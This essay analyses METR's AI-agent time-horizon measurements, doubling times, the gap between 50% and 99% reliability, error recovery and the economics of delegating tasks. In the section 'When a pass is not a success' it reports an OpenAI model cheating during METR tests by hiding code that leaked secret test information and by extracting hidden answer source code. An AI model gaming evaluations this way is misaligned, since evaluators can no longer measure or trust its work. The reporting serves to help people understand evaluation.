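On METR's original suite, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days from 2019 to early 2025, and the 80% horizon every 213. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

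The choice of tasks affects the latest figure. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old suite and 89 days on the new one, which correspond to growth of about 10 times and 17 times a year. The post *METR Time Horizons* uses the tenfold rate and compares it with roughly threefold annual growth before 2024. METR's January estimates predate its March correction, which shortened strong models' 50% horizons.

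Later estimates are close to four months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives that figure, and so does Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review in November. The calculations below use four months, which is slower than METR's January estimate for the period since 2024 and much faster than its original one.

Nobody has reliably measured the horizons of the strongest models, which fall in the range above 16 hours that METR warns about. Forecasters instead estimate them from other tests. According to Naam, one rule of thumb is that a five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, corresponds to a doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used a similar index from Anthropic to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such an estimate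 assumes that the relationship between the index and task length holds beyond the range where METR could check it.

METR warns in the title of its November update that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse at work requiring judgement than at coding. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A single doubling time may therefore describe work with checkable answers much better than other work.

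### The wait for reliable work

The table shows an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours under each of the three failure patterns compared earlier. The figures are based on two assumptions: the number of steps in a task is proportional to the time a human needs for it, and horizons at every success rate double every four months. The fourth column gives the delay between the 50% horizon reaching a given length and the 99% horizon reaching it.

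| How the agent fails | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Wait from 50% to 99% | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First error is fatal | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes | 2 years | 6% |
| Fifth error is fatal | 6.6 hours | 2.7 hours | 7 months | under 0.1% |
| Hazard falls (k = 0.6) | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds | 3.4 years | 20% |

The waits differ so much because risk falls at different rates as tasks get shorter. If the first error is fatal, a task one tenth as long carries about one tenth of the risk. Going from 99% to 99.9% reliability cuts the risk tenfold, so the task has to be ten times shorter, which means waiting 3.3 doublings, or 13 months. If the fifth error is fatal, the risk on short tasks shrinks with the fifth power of length, so the same improvement requires a task only 1.6 times shorter and takes less than three months. With k = 0.6, the task has to be 46 times shorter and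 the wait is 22 months.

Accumulation is therefore the pattern that most favours a forecast of reliable agents soon. A falling hazard gives the highest success rates on very long tasks but by far the shortest 99% horizon.

Ord first calculated such delays in 2025, assuming a constant hazard and a doubling time of seven months. The 80% horizon would reach any given length about one year after the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon after about two years, the 99% horizon after four and the 99.9% horizon after six. These figures are rounded, and the 99% delay is closer to 3.6 years. With a four-month doubling time, the 99% delay falls to about two years, so faster growth has roughly halved the wait without any change in how agents fail.

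These differences affect forecasts of when agents will complete long projects reliably. Starting from a 10-hour horizon, an agent would need about four doublings, or 16 months, to reach 50% success on a task that takes a person a working month (167 hours). Reaching 99% success on the same task would take 2 years from the start if the fifth error is fatal, 3.4 years if the first is, and 4.7 years if the hazard falls. If the hazard falls, a forecast that agents will be able to do month-long work within a year and a half could therefore be right at 50% success but more than three years too early for someone who needs 99%.

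METR's results favour a k below 1, although the task mix effect may explain much of that. Even if the hazard does fall, the 99% horizon depends on the choice of curve. Ord reports a twentyfold gap between the Weibull and logistic 99% horizons, but for the agent in the table, the difference in shape alone would produce only about a twofold gap. If both curves pass through 10 hours at 50% success and 1.5 hours at 80%, the Weibull gives a 99% horizon of 31 seconds and the logistic gives 69 seconds. The rest of the gap has to come from how the two curves fit the data at less extreme success rates, so better measurements of the 80% and 90% horizons could narrow the uncertainty considerably, even if the 99% horizon still can't be measured.

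Every wait in the table also assumes that horizons at all success rates grow at the same rate. The evidence is that the 50% and 80% horizons have nearly identical doubling times, but these are less independent than they look because both horizons come from one fitted curve. METR notes that an agent's estimated 80% horizon can go down if the agent improves on long tasks that it usually fails. The true 80% horizon may have grown faster or slower than the fitted one, and the 99% horizon is even further from the data.

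The estimated waits could also be too long, because an improving agent should pass quickly through the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found almost no rise in difficulty. In the falling-hazard case, the 99% horizon has to rise from 31 seconds to 10 hours, which takes about ten doublings, and almost four of those fall in that range. In the extreme case where an agent crossed the range instantly, the wait would drop from 3.4 years to about 2.1.

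### Choosing the tasks

If k is low because easy and hard tasks are mixed together, a user who can tell them apart can give the agent easy tasks before the 99% horizon of the whole mixture reaches their length. In the earlier example, half the tasks had a hazard of 0.1 per hour and half had a hazard of 1.0. The 99% horizon is about one minute for a task picked at random, but six minutes for the easy tasks alone. Limiting the agent to easy tasks lengthens the horizon as much as ten months of progress would.

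*The jagged frontier*, OpenAI's November update on its own research, reports that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models. The tasks may also differ in length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of work. Even so, a manager who knows these three rates can already assign work better than one who relies on a single average.

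Tasks on which an agent is 99% reliable are harder to identify. METR now runs each agent six times per task, according to its page of current measurements. An agent with a 61% chance of success on a task would pass all six runs about one time in twenty, so the tasks that GPT-5 solved every time may include some it would fail fairly often in regular use.

### Does high reliability lag behind?

Naam argues that it does, using success rates from inside two AI companies. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He calculates that 80% horizons converted from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

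Part of the gap arises because METR times contractors who are new to each project, and they can take many times as long as people who already know the code, such as OpenAI's researchers. A fixed gap also matters less than it seems when growth is exponential. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so it would delay a forecast by about 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam's more important claim is that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. If so, the delay keeps increasing.

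OpenAI's summary figures look more encouraging. From March to October, the estimated success rate of agents working alone rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Doubling the task length lowered success much less than a constant hazard predicts. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length squares the success rate, so 46% would have fallen to 21% rather than 35%. These are estimates, and researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated.

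Whether these numbers show reliability lagging depends on the curve fitted to them. If each band is placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), a Weibull curve through the two success rates gives an 80% horizon of 3 minutes in March and 10 minutes in October, tripling in seven months. A logistic curve through the same points gives 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is little change. Both curves give a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 10 minutes in October. The same results on long tasks are therefore compatible with both Naam's pessimism and an optimistic forecast of steady exponential growth. Success rates on tasks of a few minutes would be more informative than another round of results on eight-hour tasks.

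There is also a theoretical reason to expect the 80% horizon to grow more slowly than the 50% horizon. In Wang and colleagues' three-state example, an agent has a 3% chance of making a new error at each clean step. If a run succeeds only when it ends with no errors left, an agent that never repairs errors has a 50% horizon of 23 steps and an 80% horizon of 7. With a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step, these rise to about 130 and 30.

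Recovery has lengthened the 50% horizon almost sixfold and the 80% horizon fourfold, but it has not lengthened the 99% horizon. Even a one-step task has a 3% chance of failing, because an error in the last step leaves no time to repair it. To reach 99% reliability, the agent needs either a lower error rate or a final check before it submits. In that check, the agent would have to find errors it has just made, which agents do poorly when the error is a false belief.

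Direct tests of finished work also suggest that models can score well on benchmarks without producing dependable results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on its capabilities index. This is one organisation's standard, and work that falls short of it may still be useful.

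### Could better recovery make growth accelerate?

Other forecasters think horizons could grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model allows for this, and its predictions depend heavily on the assumption. According to Naam, agents in the project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, would by now complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 they would complete tasks that take people more than a year.

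Growth in task length could accelerate if agents steadily get better at repairing their errors, even without any new discovery. If an agent makes errors at a fixed rate, its horizon is inversely proportional to the share of those errors that it never repairs. Suppose that share is 50% today and falls by 10 percentage points a year. The horizon would grow by 25% in the first year, 33% in the second, 50% in the third and 100% in the fourth. In the fifth year the share would reach zero and the horizon would have no limit.

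The argument depends on the share of errors that cannot be repaired reaching zero. If one error in twenty cannot be repaired, the horizon stops growing at ten times its original length. The share cannot reach zero in Wang and colleagues' example, because an error can end the run before the agent can repair it. If their agent repaired every survivable error at the very next step, its 50% horizon would rise only from about 150 steps to about 475. That is 1.7 doublings, or less than seven months of progress at the current pace. Further growth would require the agent to make fewer errors overall, or fewer of the kind that end a run.

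A finite limit may still be very high. If an agent made on average one unrecoverable error in every 10,000 hours of human work and repaired all its others, its 50% horizon would be about 6,900 hours, more than three years of full-time work. Its 99% horizon would be about 100 hours. Unrecoverable errors therefore rule out an infinite horizon, but the horizon could still grow at an accelerating rate for a long time before the limit starts to matter. To predict when it will matter, a forecaster would need to know how often agents make such errors, and METR's success rates don't separate them from errors the agent could have repaired.

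The historical trend gives little support for this kind of acceleration. METR compared several curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, the curve that would result if the share of unrepaired errors fell steadily to zero. METR also rejected a curve that levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing, and warned that small changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

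Growth has been faster since then, but a faster exponential can look like the start of a hyperbola for a while. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the speedup to reinforcement learning, which developers have been scaling up from a small share of their computing budget. If so, the boost will end once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share, because it can then grow only as fast as the whole budget.

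Growth could also accelerate regardless of how runs fail, if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. METR examined this at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on the company's own index since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this share was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

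Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Outsiders have limited ways to check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The index covers easily verified tasks, so it may overstate the improvement in other work. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. The economists leave open how much came from AI.

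If research does speed up, the waits in the table shorten in proportion, so an agent with a falling hazard would still take almost six times as long to go from 50% to 99% as one that fails at its fifth error. The four-month doubling time probably already includes some of this speedup, so a forecaster who also applies the 1.9-fold acceleration may count the same gain twice.

### When a pass is not a success

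All these calculations assume that each run clearly succeeded or failed. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended mostly on how METR scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

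| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The highest and lowest estimates are more than four and a half doublings apart, or about 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. That gap is larger than the difference between many rival forecasts. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the model was not far ahead of its competitors on software and research tasks.

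Counting cheating as failure measures how often the agent does the work as instructed, but it may understate ability, since the agent might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the runs with cheating avoids assuming that the agent would otherwise have failed, but it left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been informative, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours. Counting cheating as success measures how often the agent can satisfy the scoring program, which is of little use to someone who wants working software.

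Cheating fits neither common explanation of why long runs fail, that small errors pile up or that the agent loses control of the task. An agent that cheats may have worked coherently for hours towards the wrong goal. METR adds that the prompt and the wording of a task can affect how often agents cheat, so the same model could have a different horizon under different instructions.

The standard of success matters for honest runs too. In follow-up work, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Code can pass its tests and still be unfit to use, so a forecast based on automatic scoring predicts when agents will pass tests on month-long tasks. People might not accept the work until considerably later.

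### What a failure costs

Whether a 50% horizon is long enough depends on the cost of checking and of failure. Suppose a 40-hour job costs $4,000 if a person does it. An agent's attempt costs $100, checking the result costs $400, and a person does the job from scratch if the agent fails. The expected cost of trying the agent first is

$500 + (1 − p) · $4,000

where p is the agent's chance of success. This is less than $4,000 whenever p is above 12.5%. At 50% success the employer pays $2,500 on average and saves $1,500 per job.

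An agent that succeeds well below 50% of the time can therefore be useful when checking its work is cheap, but whether it is worth trying depends on how it fails. The agent with the 10-hour horizon succeeds on 20% of 40-hour tasks if its hazard falls, which saves the employer $300 per job. If its hazard is constant, it succeeds on 6% and the employer loses money. Retries would raise the 20% only if success depends on luck within each run, not if a fifth of the tasks are easy for the agent and the rest impossible.

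If checking the work takes almost as long as doing it, a 50% success rate is no longer enough. With a check that costs $3,000 instead of $400, the agent has to succeed more than 77.5% of the time before it saves money. Much research and strategic work is this slow to check, because a reviewer may have to repeat the analysis to find a bad assumption.

The calculation is very different when a check cannot undo an error. Suppose the agent with 20% success also has a small chance of causing $100,000 of damage in each run, for example by deleting customer records. One accident would cancel the savings from 333 jobs, so the employer saves money only if accidents happen in fewer than 0.3% of runs. Even 300 runs without an accident would not rule out a true rate of 1%.

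For work with irreversible consequences, the relevant quantity is the chance that an agent takes a damaging action during a task, even one it completes successfully. A 99% time horizon does not measure this risk, because it reflects only how often the agent succeeds. An agent that fails half its tasks by submitting harmless drafts could do less damage than one that succeeds 99% of the time and empties a bank account in the remaining 1%.

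Employers can also lower this risk without waiting for a better model. They can give the agent a copy of the data, limit what it can delete, or require approval before payments, much as Cuadron and colleagues required confirmation before an agent changed a booking. These measures make some fatal errors recoverable. They take time and money, and approval helps only if the approver understands what the agent is about to do. But where they work, employers can use an agent with a long 50% horizon and a short 99% horizon for jobs that would otherwise be too dangerous to delegate.
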